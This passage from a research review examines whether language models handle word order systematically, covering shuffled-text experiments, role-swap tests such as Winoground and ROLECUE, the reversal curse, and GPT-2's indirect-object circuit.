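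The formula also favours poor explanations. If a model's best score on an expression is 0.4, the largest possible gap is 0.4, so its consistency is at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. With a best score of 0.8, consistency can be as low as 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Among the twelve models, Llama-2-7B had the highest consistency for direct answers, 0.73, but restored only 12.6% of the inputs. Qwen-3-14B restored the most, 31.1%, with a consistency of 0.59.

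The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the people knew they had to restore the order, while the printed prompt for direct answers doesn't include that requirement.

Kang and colleagues do not report how often a model restores an expression from all 23 of its wrong orders. DeepSeek averages 62.2%, so the share of expressions it restores from all 23 could be anywhere from zero to 62.2%.

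### Writing a sentence in a given order

Sakai and colleagues adapted CommonGen, a test in which a model writes a sentence containing a few given words. In their version, Ordered CommonGen, the words must also appear in the order listed. For "throw, dog, frisbee, catch", a correct answer is "She would throw her dog a frisbee so he could catch it." For "dog, catch, frisbee, throw", the model could write "The dog catches the frisbee when the boy throws it." Other forms of a word, such as "catches", also count.

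The test has 192 sets of four words. Each set appears in all 24 orders and with six wordings of the instruction, which makes 27,648 prompts for each of 36 models. Sakai and colleagues also ran the test without the phrase "in the specified order" to see whether models responded to the instruction.

They measured how many sentences contained all four words, and how many had them in the right order. They also calculated a "diverse rate", the number of different sentences a model wrote for the 24 orders, divided by 24. All figures in the table are percentages.

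| Model | All four words | All four in the right order | In the right order without the phrase | Diverse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 98.9 | 74.4 | 19.0 | 98.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 66.8 | 19.5 | 94.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.7 | 53.3 | 23.1 | 86.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 89.2 | 32.7 | 16.2 | 84.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.1 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 82.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77.4 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 98.8 |

The phrase raised the score of Llama 3.1 405B from 19.0% to 74.4%, but it had almost no effect on Gemma 2 2B or Mixtral 8x7B. When Gemma received "dock", "dog", "jump" and "water" with one of the instructions, it wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" for all 24 orders, although that sentence is right for only one of them.

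Mixtral had the highest diverse rate of the 36 models, and its sentence nearly always changed when the order changed, but it put all the words in the required order less than a fifth of the time. So a changing output doesn't show that a model is using the order correctly, just as a stable explanation in OrderProbe isn't necessarily correct.

Some patterns of nouns and verbs were much harder than others. For sets with two nouns and two verbs, the models averaged 46.9% when the order was verb, noun, verb, noun, but 27.5% when both nouns came first. Each of these sets appears equally often in both patterns, so a difference in vocabulary cannot explain the gap. A simple preference for alternating nouns and verbs cannot explain it either, because the models averaged 29.6% on noun, verb, noun, verb.

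One pattern makes a good sentence from any four words in any order: "My favorite words are apple, place, tree, and pick." Sakai and colleagues put this sentence in the prompt as a solved example. Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 74.4% to 87.8%, but most models got worse, and Mistral 7B's fell from 40.7% to 22.1%. Many models kept writing natural sentences with the words in a different order, even though they could have copied the example's pattern.

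The example also shows that a model could get full marks for order by copying the pattern every time, without having to relate the words to one another. High scores on Ordered CommonGen therefore show that a model can follow an order, but not that it can build 24 different meanings from the same words.

All 36 models date from 2024 or earlier, and there is no known rerun with newer ones, so the best score of about 74% does not show what current models can do.

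### Failing to notice nonsense

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and predicts whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, a sentence about boats lying within feet of fashionable bars and restaurants entails "There are boats close to bars and restaurants." Sinha and colleagues shuffled both sentences so that no word stayed in its original position. The second became "bars restaurants are There and to close boats", and RoBERTa, trained for this task, still labeled the pair "entailment".

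These shuffled sentences are not permitted orderings, because they have no correct label. Sinha and colleagues instead checked how often a model gave the label that was correct for the original pair. A high score is bad, because it means the model treats nonsense much like the real sentences.

They tried 100 shuffles of each pair and described three imaginary models for comparison. One labels every shuffled pair neutral, because a meaningless sentence neither entails nor contradicts anything. Another can't interpret the shuffled sentences and picks a label at random. The last ignores word order and always gives the same label as before the shuffle.

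The table compares RoBERTa's results on MNLI, a widely used set of sentence pairs, with what these imaginary models would score. The calculation assumes the three labels are equally common and the model that ignores order matches RoBERTa's accuracy of 90.6% on the original pairs. The last column covers only pairs the model judged correctly before the shuffle.

| | Pairs where at least one shuffle gets the original label (%) | Pairs where more than a third do (%) | Average share of shuffles that do (%) |
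|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Random label | 100 | 48 | 33 |
| Ignores word order | 91 | 91 | 100 |
| RoBERTa | 98.7 | 79.4 | 70.7 |

The 98.7% figure is the least informative, since random labels would do even better with 100 attempts. The 70.7% average is stronger evidence. It is more than twice the chance rate, so RoBERTa was getting much of its answer from the words alone, but it is also well below 100%, so the order made some difference. RoBERTa was usually confident about the shuffled pairs it labelled this way, so random guessing is an unlikely explanation.

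Part of the effect may come from clues that remain after shuffling. RoBERTa and similar models gave the original label more often when the shuffled words had their usual kinds of neighbours, such as a noun next to an adjective. But the models still gave the original label about 66% of the time on the shuffles that kept the fewest original word pairs. Tests in Chinese produced similar results.

Two experts in the task labelled 200 shuffled pairs and got 58% and 38% right. RoBERTa scored 100% on the same pairs, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen shuffles that it labelled correctly, so the comparison is unfair to the experts. Their results do show that people often find it hard to recover the original label from a shuffled pair.

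Sinha and colleagues then trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled sentences. The share of sentence pairs for which at least one shuffle got the original label fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while accuracy on normal sentences stayed at about 91%. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would score about 33%, so the training removed nearly all of the effect this measure can detect. Ordinary training had not required the model to treat shuffled sentences differently from normal ones.

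### Shuffled text and later models

No known study has rerun this test on models from 2025 or 2026, but later researchers have shuffled other kinds of text. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) cites earlier work in which shuffling hurt performance more on some tasks than on others. One of the more sensitive tasks was judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, which depends in large part on word order.

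A model might seem insensitive to word order because it first puts shuffled words back in place. *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas, 2024) tested this by giving Llama 2 and Flan-T5 science questions, each with two supporting facts. The larger Llama 2 model answered 90% correctly with the facts and an example of how to reason from them, but 55% from the question alone, so it was not relying only on knowledge from training. Shuffling the words within the facts made little difference. But when the models were asked to restore the shuffled facts, Llama 2 restored only 10% and Flan-T5 21%, mostly short sentences.

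Mehrafarin and colleagues take this as evidence against silent repair, but it is not conclusive, because a model might recover enough of a sentence's structure to answer a question without being able to write the sentence out. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) supports a version of the repair explanation. It proposes that when a normal question follows garbled text, a model gradually infers how the garbled keywords belong together. As evidence, it compares the model's internal representations of the garbled text with those of a normal version as the model processes more of the question.

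Work on newer models has concentrated on written reasoning. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families write out their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. They then changed the order of this text and gave it back to a model, which had to choose the answer. In one set-up with 1,500 questions, accuracy was:

| Reasoning text given to the model | Accuracy (%) |
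|---|---|
| None | 49.9 |
| All words shuffled | 69.6 |
| Three-word pieces shuffled | 78.3 |
| Whole sentences shuffled | 83.5 |
| Original order | 84.2 |

When all the words in the reasoning were shuffled, more than half of its benefit remained. Removing sentences such as "the answer is C" changed little, so the benefit did not come mainly from copying a stated answer. Encyclopedia passages on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the words had to come from reasoning about the question. Short phrases mattered too, because keeping the words in groups of three recovered much of the benefit lost in full shuffling.

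Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the words of three models' reasoning and made each model answer immediately. The effect depended heavily on the type of problem. On competition mathematics, OLMo-3.1-32B went from 78.0% to 77.7% and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 88.7% to 89.7%, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91.3% to 62.2%. With no reasoning text, none of them scored above 4%. On programming problems, shuffling cut OLMo's score from 55.9% to 0.25% and DeepSeek's from 63.5% to 27.2%.

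These mathematics problems have whole-number answers, and the reasoning usually contains the answer, so a model may be able to find it even when the text is shuffled. Chen and colleagues found that hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero. The instructions in a computer program have to come in a particular order, so a model given the program's words shuffled still has to work out that order. A model that is insensitive to shuffling may therefore still be able to use word order, because some tasks require little more than the words themselves.

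### Too much dependence on order and too little

In many languages, speakers can rearrange parts of a sentence without changing who did what. In Hindi, for example, "in the field" can come before or after the verb in "the child is playing in the field", with only a slight change of emphasis. In *Lost in Reordering*, Nhayakkat, Verma and colleagues (2026) rearranged 1,319 primary-school mathematics problems in Hindi and Malayalam in this way. They kept phrases such as "with Ram" together and made five versions of each problem, all with the same answer.

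All six models did worse on the rearranged problems. In Hindi, with written reasoning but no solved examples, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 56.6% to 25.4% and GPT-OSS-20B from 84.0% to 73.6%. The smallest drop was 3.7 points, for Qwen3-30B. Giving the models three solved examples did not eliminate the drop.

Some of these drops may reflect unclear questions rather than a failure to handle a normal word order. Nhayakkat and colleagues checked the rearranged problems with another language model and with programs that score how similar two texts are in meaning. The similarity scores are weak evidence because the programs are insensitive to word order. For Malayalam, one program rated the careful rearrangements 99.6% similar on average and completely random ones 99.1%. Scores from native speakers on the same problems would be a better check.

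Models coped with far worse disorder in shuffled reasoning than in these Hindi problems. The Hindi problems are questions, and a model needs the order to tell which number belongs to which person or object. Reasoning already states many of the relations that a reader has to work out from a question. Wang and Wei found the same difference when they shuffled the questions instead of the reasoning, as models then needed much longer stretches of intact text to keep their accuracy.

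Some reorderings change the right answer and others don't, so we can tell whether a model depends on order too much or too little only by comparing its answers with the right ones. The models in OrderProbe and the Hindi test depended on order too much, because their success varied between orders that had the same answer. Gemma depended on order too little when it wrote the same sentence about the dog and the dock for 24 different orders, as did RoBERTa when it labelled nonsense as if it were English.

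Both faults break systematicity, and fixing one can worsen the other. A model made less sensitive to order might do better on the rearranged Hindi problems but find it harder to tell a sentence from its reversal. A test therefore needs both kinds of reordering to show that a model has learned when order matters.

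## Swapping who did what to whom

The smallest reordering swaps two parts of a sentence and leaves the rest in place. Swapping the animals in "the lion hunted the zebra" reverses who hunted whom, so the answer to "Who did the hunting?" has to change too. Other swaps don't change the answer. German articles show who acts on whom, so "der Mann beißt den Hund" and "den Hund beißt der Mann" both mean that the man bites the dog. There are so few orderings that an experimenter can easily test them all. It is harder to ensure that the model has to use the sentence's grammar to answer.

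### The plausibility shortcut

Given "the lion hunted the zebra", a model can answer that the lion did the hunting without using word order, because lions hunt zebras and not the reverse. The same guess is wrong for "the zebra hunted the lion". A test that contains only natural sentences won't reveal this problem, because the guess is nearly always right.

*Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) helps explain why this shortcut works well on ordinary text. In most simple clauses, the words alone are enough to identify the subject, because the subject is usually a person or animal and the object is usually a thing. In the paper's English sample, both were people or animals in only about 10% of sentences, and a thing acted on a person or animal in about 5%. The paper predicts that models which do well without word order will struggle with sentences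 where the order is crucial.

Models may also use the shortcut only when a sentence is hard. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed." For the implausible versions, they gave each noun a verb that suits a different noun, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted." They asked the models questions such as who did the chasing.

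Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning, were about 80% accurate with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% accurate with six. With one or two nested clauses, they did about equally well on plausible and implausible sentences. With three or more, they did better on the plausible ones, and with six the average gap was more than nine points. Claude had the largest median gap, 26.8 points across all depths and types of question. On questions about the consequences of an action, the models did worse when the sentences were plausible.

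The plausible and implausible sentences are not reorderings of each other, and the implausible ones contain unusual verbs such as "echolocated". Vocabulary could therefore explain part of the gap, although it does not easily explain why the gap was so small for the simplest sentences. Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people on eight sentences in total. Plausibility helped people at some depths and hurt at others, but the sample is too small to say much about people in general.

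*A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) made comprehension harder in another way, by giving models a second task at the same time. When the correct answer was "yes", this widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for every model, mainly by lowering accuracy on the implausible ones. GPT-4o also often failed on passive sentences. The paper concludes that under this load the models relied mainly on plausibility and the order of the main words, and made little use of function words such as "by". A model that gets a simple swapped sentence right may therefore still rely on these cues when the task is harder.

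### Reversible sentences and balanced pairs

The usual remedy is to choose participants who could each plausibly do the action to the other. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) compared human and model plausibility scores for various events, and included reversible sentences such as "The cheerleader kissed the quarterback."

A model may still associate kissing more with cheerleaders than with quarterbacks. A balanced pair controls for this by including both versions of the sentence, so each participant is the doer once and the receiver once. A model that always names the cheerleader then gets one answer right and one wrong.

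This still leaves another shortcut, which is to name whoever comes first. In active English sentences the first noun is normally the doer, so this habit gets both members of the pair right. Adding the passive versions exposes it:

| Sentence | Doer | Always "cheerleader" | Always the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheerleader kissed the quarterback | cheerleader | right | right |
| The quarterback kissed the cheerleader | quarterback | wrong | right |
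| The quarterback was kissed by the cheerleader | cheerleader | right | wrong |
| The cheerleader was kissed by the quarterback | quarterback | wrong | wrong |

Each shortcut gets two of the four answers right. The table shows active and passive reorderings separately because the passive sentences add the words "was" and "by".

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) varied whether verbs fit the participants' roles, either by swapping the participants or by changing the form of the verb. People showed the same processing pattern in both cases, but none of the models did. A result from swapping participants therefore may not carry over to other ways of reversing the roles, which is another reason to test both kinds of change.

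### Comparing a sentence with its swap and its passive

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied how models represent sentences internally. They compared each of 94 reversible sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive that changed the structure but kept the meaning ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and a swap that reversed the meaning within the same structure ("The author saved the lawyer").

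The researchers ran each sentence through four models (BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon), recorded the activity of the models' internal units as a list of numbers, and calculated how similar the lists were. In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the swapped version than to the passive. But when 117 people rated the similarity of such sentences, they rated the passive as closer.

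The models' result is less surprising given that the swapped sentence contains exactly the same words as the original, while the passive adds two. A representation that recorded only which words appear would also place the original closer to the swapped sentence than to the passive. The measure shows which features dominate the representation, and a small part of the representation could still contain information about roles.

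Denning and colleagues looked for that information in a second experiment. They wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, ranging from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the milk that was given to the woman by the man." For each pair of sentences, a simple program had to determine whether the same person did the giving in both, using only the models' internal numbers. They trained the program on ten constructions and tested it on the other two, so it could not succeed by memorising constructions.

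The program was mostly less than 60% accurate when it used the internal units, where guessing would give 50%. Its best results with these units came from one layer of GPT-2, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers had left out. It did much better, reaching 79%, with one of BERT's attention heads, which control how much each word draws on the others. For comparison, about 70% of people rated pairs with the same roles as more similar than pairs with opposite roles.

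BERT therefore contained usable information about who did what, even though this had little effect on its overall representation of a sentence. The study did not test the models with questions, because a wrong answer might only mean that a model had misunderstood the question. As a result, it does not measure behavioural systematicity. The models were also small, with at most eight billion weights, and had been trained only to predict words, not to follow instructions.

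### The consistency probe

Goodwin and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether correct answers carry over to reorderings. They took sentence pairs that a network had classified correctly and swapped the two sentences in each pair. The networks also classified every swapped pair of equivalent sentences correctly, but only about six in ten swapped negation pairs, such as "all blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug".

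The negation results varied widely around their averages. Goodwin and colleagues used 20 groups of invented nouns and verbs, and the standard deviation between groups was 31 to 38 points. It was less than one point on new sentences made of familiar words. Every group of invented words appeared in the same sentence patterns, so a network following a general rule would have done about equally well on all of them. With about nine times as much training data, the standard deviation was still 24 to 35 points.

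Each network converted the two sentences into lists of numbers separately, then compared the lists. Swapping the sentences changed only which list came first in the comparison, so the error must have arisen there, where nothing in the design guaranteed that negation would work the same way in both directions. This explanation does not apply to present-day language models, which read both sentences as one continuous text. The method still works for any model, including on pairs such as "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".

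### Winoground

Images offer another way to check whether a model has understood who did what. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 items, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Many of the swaps involve places, numbers or descriptions, so the test covers more than who did what to whom.

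For each item, the model rates how well each caption fits each image, which gives four ratings. There are three ways to score them:

- The text score gives credit if the right caption gets the higher rating for both images.
- The image score gives credit if the right image gets the higher rating for both captions.
- The group score gives credit only if the model meets both of these conditions.

A model passes the group score only if it rates both correct pairings higher than both wrong ones. If it rates the four pairings at random, any two are equally likely to come out on top. There are six possible pairs and only one is right, so the chance level is one in six, or 16.7%.

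The next table shows the scores of people and some of the first models tested, in percent.

| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VisualBERT | 15.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Every model's group score was below chance, and the best was VinVL's 14.5%. A model can score below chance because random ratings sometimes pass, while a model that rates the same image higher for both captions always fails. When both images came from the same series of photographs, most models failed every item.

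The human score is probably an underestimate. The participants saw one image and one caption at a time and judged whether they matched. All ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both images in its item, because a child who looks at someone through a magnifying glass is also a child with a magnifying glass. Thrush and colleagues expect people would do better if they saw both images and both captions together.

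Models also face difficulties on Winoground besides word order. In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) examined all 400 items and concluded that only 171 directly test whether a model can combine the meanings of words. In others, the important object is tiny or blurred, the caption is awkward, or the model needs extra knowledge, such as the French words for "hot" and "cold". CLIP got a group score of zero on the 38 items where the important object was hard to see.

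Diwan and colleagues also reworded each caption in several ways. The models' representations of the text clearly separated the versions of one caption from the versions of the other, but the rewording didn't help the models match captions to images. The researchers suspect the main weakness was in combining text with images rather than in understanding the text. A low Winoground score therefore does not show that a model misread the captions.

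### Later Winoground scores

Scores have risen a lot since 2022. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, report a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1. The earlier best was 58.75%, for GPT-4V with specially designed prompts. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports 66.0%, a record for open-source systems, with a method that analyses the objects and relations in each caption. There are no known published scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

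Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score is too strict. They propose adding up the ratings for the two correct pairings and giving credit if the total is higher than for the two wrong ones. By this measure GPT-4.1 scores 91.38%, which they describe as the first result above human performance. An invented example shows how the two scores can differ:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.4 |
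| Image B | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The correct pairings add up to 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and the wrong ones to 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, so the model passes the looser test. But it fails the group score because it rates caption A higher for both images. In the looser test, its high rating for one correct pairing makes up for its mistake on the other image.

The looser score makes sense if the goal is to sort captions when each is known to belong to exactly one image. The group score is better for testing systematicity, because a model should not be able to make up for failing on one arrangement by doing well on the other. It is also uneven to compare a model's looser score with the human figure of 85.5%, because random ratings pass the looser test half the time and the human figure comes from the stricter group score.

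### Doer first or receiver first

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) separates reading the sentence from understanding the image. Its test has 192 generated images of two people, one in a red shirt and one in blue, in which one acts on the other, for example by pushing or carrying them. Each image comes with sentences in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla, some naming the doer first and others the receiver. English uses the passive to put the receiver first, as in "Blue is pushed by red." The other languages can mark the roles in other ways, such as with case endings.

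The models answer three kinds of question. Given only the image, they must identify which person performs the action. Given only the sentence, they must identify which person it describes as performing the action. Given both, they must determine whether the sentence correctly describes who performs the action in the image. Each question appears twice, with the answer options reversed the second time, so that a preference for option A or B doesn't affect the result.

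A model that always takes the first noun to be the doer gets every sentence right when the doer comes first and every sentence wrong when the receiver comes first. Random guessing would score about 50% on both. For six of the eight main models, the table shows the percentage of correct answers from the sentence alone when the receiver comes first.

| Model | English | German | Turkish | Japanese | Bangla | Korean |
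|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 1.4 | 41.8 | 12.5 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 16.7 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 | 45.8 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.5 | 87.5 | 100 | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100 | 36.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

MiniCPM's scores in German, Turkish, English and Bangla are far below 50%, as expected if it used the first-noun shortcut. Qwen3-VL-8B seems to have used the shortcut mainly in English, where it failed on most simple passives despite a perfect score in three other languages. It did much better on the English passives when the input also included the image, so even within one language its success depended on how the question was asked.

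Each percentage comes from only 22 or 24 different sentences, so one sentence is worth more than four points. Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B scored 100% on these simple sentences in all six languages. Every action appears once with red as the doer and once with blue, so the two models got both sentences in every swapped pair right. Abtahi and Maksud also tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whose scores were generally high but varied somewhat between languages.

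When the models had to compare a sentence with an image, MiniCPM was right on only 6.8% of German and 6.0% of Turkish items that named the receiver of the action first. This again fits the first-noun shortcut, which makes a model reject correct descriptions and accept wrong ones.

InternVL3.5-8B, a smaller model, scored 54.5% on Japanese items with the receiver first, even though it was at least 99% accurate on the images and the sentences separately. It answered "yes" to 99.4% of the correct descriptions and 90.3% of the wrong ones, so most of its errors came from a tendency to agree. When Abtahi and Maksud raised the threshold for counting an answer as "yes", its accuracy rose to 87.8%. They chose the threshold using labelled examples of other actions, so this figure is not directly comparable with the original score. But it shows that the model had much more information about the roles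 than its answers reflected.

Changing the instructions did not reliably help. On one set of Japanese items, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 62.5% to 55.2% when it was warned about unusual word order, and to 54.2% when it was told to identify the doer in the image and in the sentence before comparing them. The model had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment did not test whether writing out the steps would have helped. All the instructions were in English, which may have affected the results in the other languages.

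### The reversal curse

The reversal curse is a failure to recall a fact in the opposite direction from the one in which a model learned it. A model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to answer "Who is Bob's wife?" The tests above differ because they put the sentence in the prompt, and a model with the reversal curse might still answer correctly if its prompt contained the sentence about Alice and Bob. Treating the two directions differently is not always a mistake. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that exchanging the two sides of an everyday statement often changes what it conveys. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem in a model with one billion weights by adding statements such as "The name of Bob is Bob" and "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice"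 to the training data, which never stated directly that Bob's wife is Alice. Accuracy on the reversed questions rose from almost zero to about 50%. It was close to 100% when each name was a single token and about 10% when each name was three tokens long. Some of the remaining errors came from a new shortcut, in which the model copied the name in the question and answered that Bob's wife was Bob.

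## How models keep track of which word fills which role

Correct answers to two orderings do not show whether the same process produced both, so researchers also examine how models work internally.

They have done this most thoroughly with prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Two changes to this prompt are easy to confuse:

- Swapping the first two names gives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The prompt contains the same words as before, and the answer is still Mary.
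- Exchanging the roles gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The answer becomes John. The prompt now contains Mary twice and John once, so it is a reordering of the original only if the answer counts as part of the sentence.

### Three ways to get the name right

A model might store whole prompts with their answers, in which case each success would be independent of the others. It might instead use a shortcut based on position, such as always answering with the second name, much as some models in ROLECUE treated the first noun as the doer. Or it might bind each name to a role, linking John to the giver and Mary to the receiver, as in Smolensky's scheme of roles and fillers.

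Making either change, both or neither gives four prompts. The table shows how each arrangement would handle them if the store held only the original prompt.

| Prompt | Right answer | Stored strings | Always the second name | Names bound to roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary …, John gave | Mary | right | right | right |
| Mary and John …, John gave | Mary | no entry | wrong | right |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | John | no entry | wrong | right |
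| Mary and John …, Mary gave | John | no entry | right | right |

The position shortcut gets half the prompts right, but never both orderings of the same words. A larger store could hold all four prompts, so only testing with new names would distinguish it from binding words to roles.

Even success with new names would not prove that a model binds names to roles. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a rule by which a model could check whether the repeated name came first or second, then answer with the name in the other position. This rule gives the right answer to all four prompts with any two names, but it doesn't use any information about giving or receiving.

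### How GPT-2 chooses the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small handles these prompts. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with 124 million weights and 144 attention heads. Each head copies information from earlier words to later ones, and it "attends" most to the words it copies most from. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that does most of the work. In simplified form, it has three steps:

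1. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Other heads obtain the same information through the word after the first "John".
2. At the final "to", four heads attend to the second "John" and pass on the recorded information. This reduces the attention that later heads give to John. Wang and colleagues call these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.
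3. Also at "to", three "name mover" heads attend to the earlier names and copy the one that gets the most attention. With John suppressed, that is Mary.

Wang and colleagues summarised this as an algorithm that finds all the names, removes any that occur twice and outputs the one that remains. GPT-2 gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. The average probability of the right name was 49%, because GPT-2 also assigned some probability to words other than the two names.

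To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences containing three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated. The circuit alone kept 87% of GPT-2's average score gap between the right and wrong names. The researchers also disabled the three name movers. Other heads took over the copying, and the gap shrank by only 5%.

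A further experiment shows what the S-inhibition heads pass on. The researchers ran GPT-2 on one prompt but replaced the output of these four heads with their output from a different prompt. Throughout the table, GPT-2's own prompt is "John and Mary …, John gave". A positive gap means GPT-2 gives Mary a higher probability than John, and a negative gap means the reverse. The numbers are averages over many names and sentence patterns.

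| Prompt that supplied the S-inhibition output | Repeated name | Position of that name | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary …, John gave (no change) | John | first | 3.55 |
| Mary and John …, Mary gave | Mary | first | 1.77 |
| Mary and John …, John gave | John | second | −0.99 |
| John and Mary …, Mary gave | Mary | second | −3.16 |

The heads' output from "Mary and John …, John gave" reversed GPT-2's preference, even though John is the repeated name in both prompts, so the heads must pass on more than the name. Wang and colleagues estimate that the position of the repeated name has more than twice the effect of the name itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the main signal as "don't attend to the name in the first position" or "in the second position", depending on the prompt.

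This explains how GPT-2 can get both orderings right for the same reason. The same heads work out the position of the repeated name in each prompt, and using position works for any name, as in the circuit that Tang and colleagues found for coloured discs. But GPT-2's circuit is more like the rule in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* than like binding, because it finds the name that occurs once and does not need to represent Mary as the receiver.

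### All nine million sentences of one kind

GPT-2 averages 99.3%. If a test contained both orderings of every prompt and the average were the same, GPT-2 would get both right in at least 98.6% of pairs. The failures are still informative, because a rule that works for any name should not fail more often on some names than on others.

Mehta (2024), in *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (indirect object identification), looked for such a pattern by running GPT-2 small on every prompt of one kind. Mehta used the original names, places, objects and sentence patterns, but only the versions in which the repeated name comes first, such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". GPT-2 scored the wrong name above the right one in 1.348% of the roughly nine million prompts, or about 125,000.

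The failures were concentrated in certain names. When Lisa was the repeated name and Katie the right answer, the average score gap was only 0.02, compared with 1.82 when Lisa appeared with other names. The gap had a standard deviation of 1.19 across prompts, so GPT-2 probably got about half of the Lisa and Katie prompts wrong. The next hardest names to pair with Lisa were Alicia, Michelle, Samantha and Lindsay, with average gaps between 0.20 and 0.28.

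Larger versions of the model failed much less often. GPT-2 Medium got 0.044% of the prompts wrong and GPT-2 Large 0.064%, and Mehta found no obvious pattern in their failures.

The run was exhaustive, but it does not measure how often GPT-2 gets every reordering of a prompt right. It leaves out every prompt in which the right name comes first, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to". It includes pairs of prompts in which two names trade places throughout, so that one prompt repeats Katie and has Lisa as the answer, and the other does the reverse. However, Mehta does not report how often GPT-2 got both versions right.

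The order Mehta omitted, in which the right name comes first, may be easier for GPT-2. Wang and colleagues used both orders and found a failure rate of 0.7%, about half of Mehta's. If the two sets of prompts are otherwise comparable, GPT-2 must fail much less often when the right name comes first.

### Prompts that break the algorithm

The algorithm that removes repeated names cannot choose a name when both occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", before "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2's failure rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the failure rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

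The increase supports the claim that GPT-2 relies on repetition. But GPT-2 still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time, which the algorithm cannot explain. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested similar prompts, with "Mary was happy" between the opening clause and "John gave a drink to". They report that GPT-2 favoured Mary about 89% of the time. This figure may not come from counting correct answers, because it matches the probability that corresponds to the average score gap.

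Surprisingly, the published circuit alone did better on these prompts than the full GPT-2 model. Its average score gap was 2.72, compared with 2.12 for the full model. When Mary occurred three times, the gap was 3.17 for the circuit and 1.23 for the full model.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was isolated. The circuit keeps the connections that detect the second "John" but not those that would detect the second "Mary". Removing those connections in effect determined which name the circuit would suppress, so its success came partly from the test and did not show how GPT-2 solves the problem.

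Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary", without adding any heads, brought the circuit's behaviour closer to GPT-2's. In the full model, two of the S-inhibition heads still attend mostly to the second "John", which may be why GPT-2 usually gets the answer right.

GPT-2 also favoured the correct name more strongly when it came first, although swapping the first two names does not change the answer. One early head attended mostly to whichever name came first, and Nainani and colleagues suspect that it helps determine which name GPT-2 suppresses.

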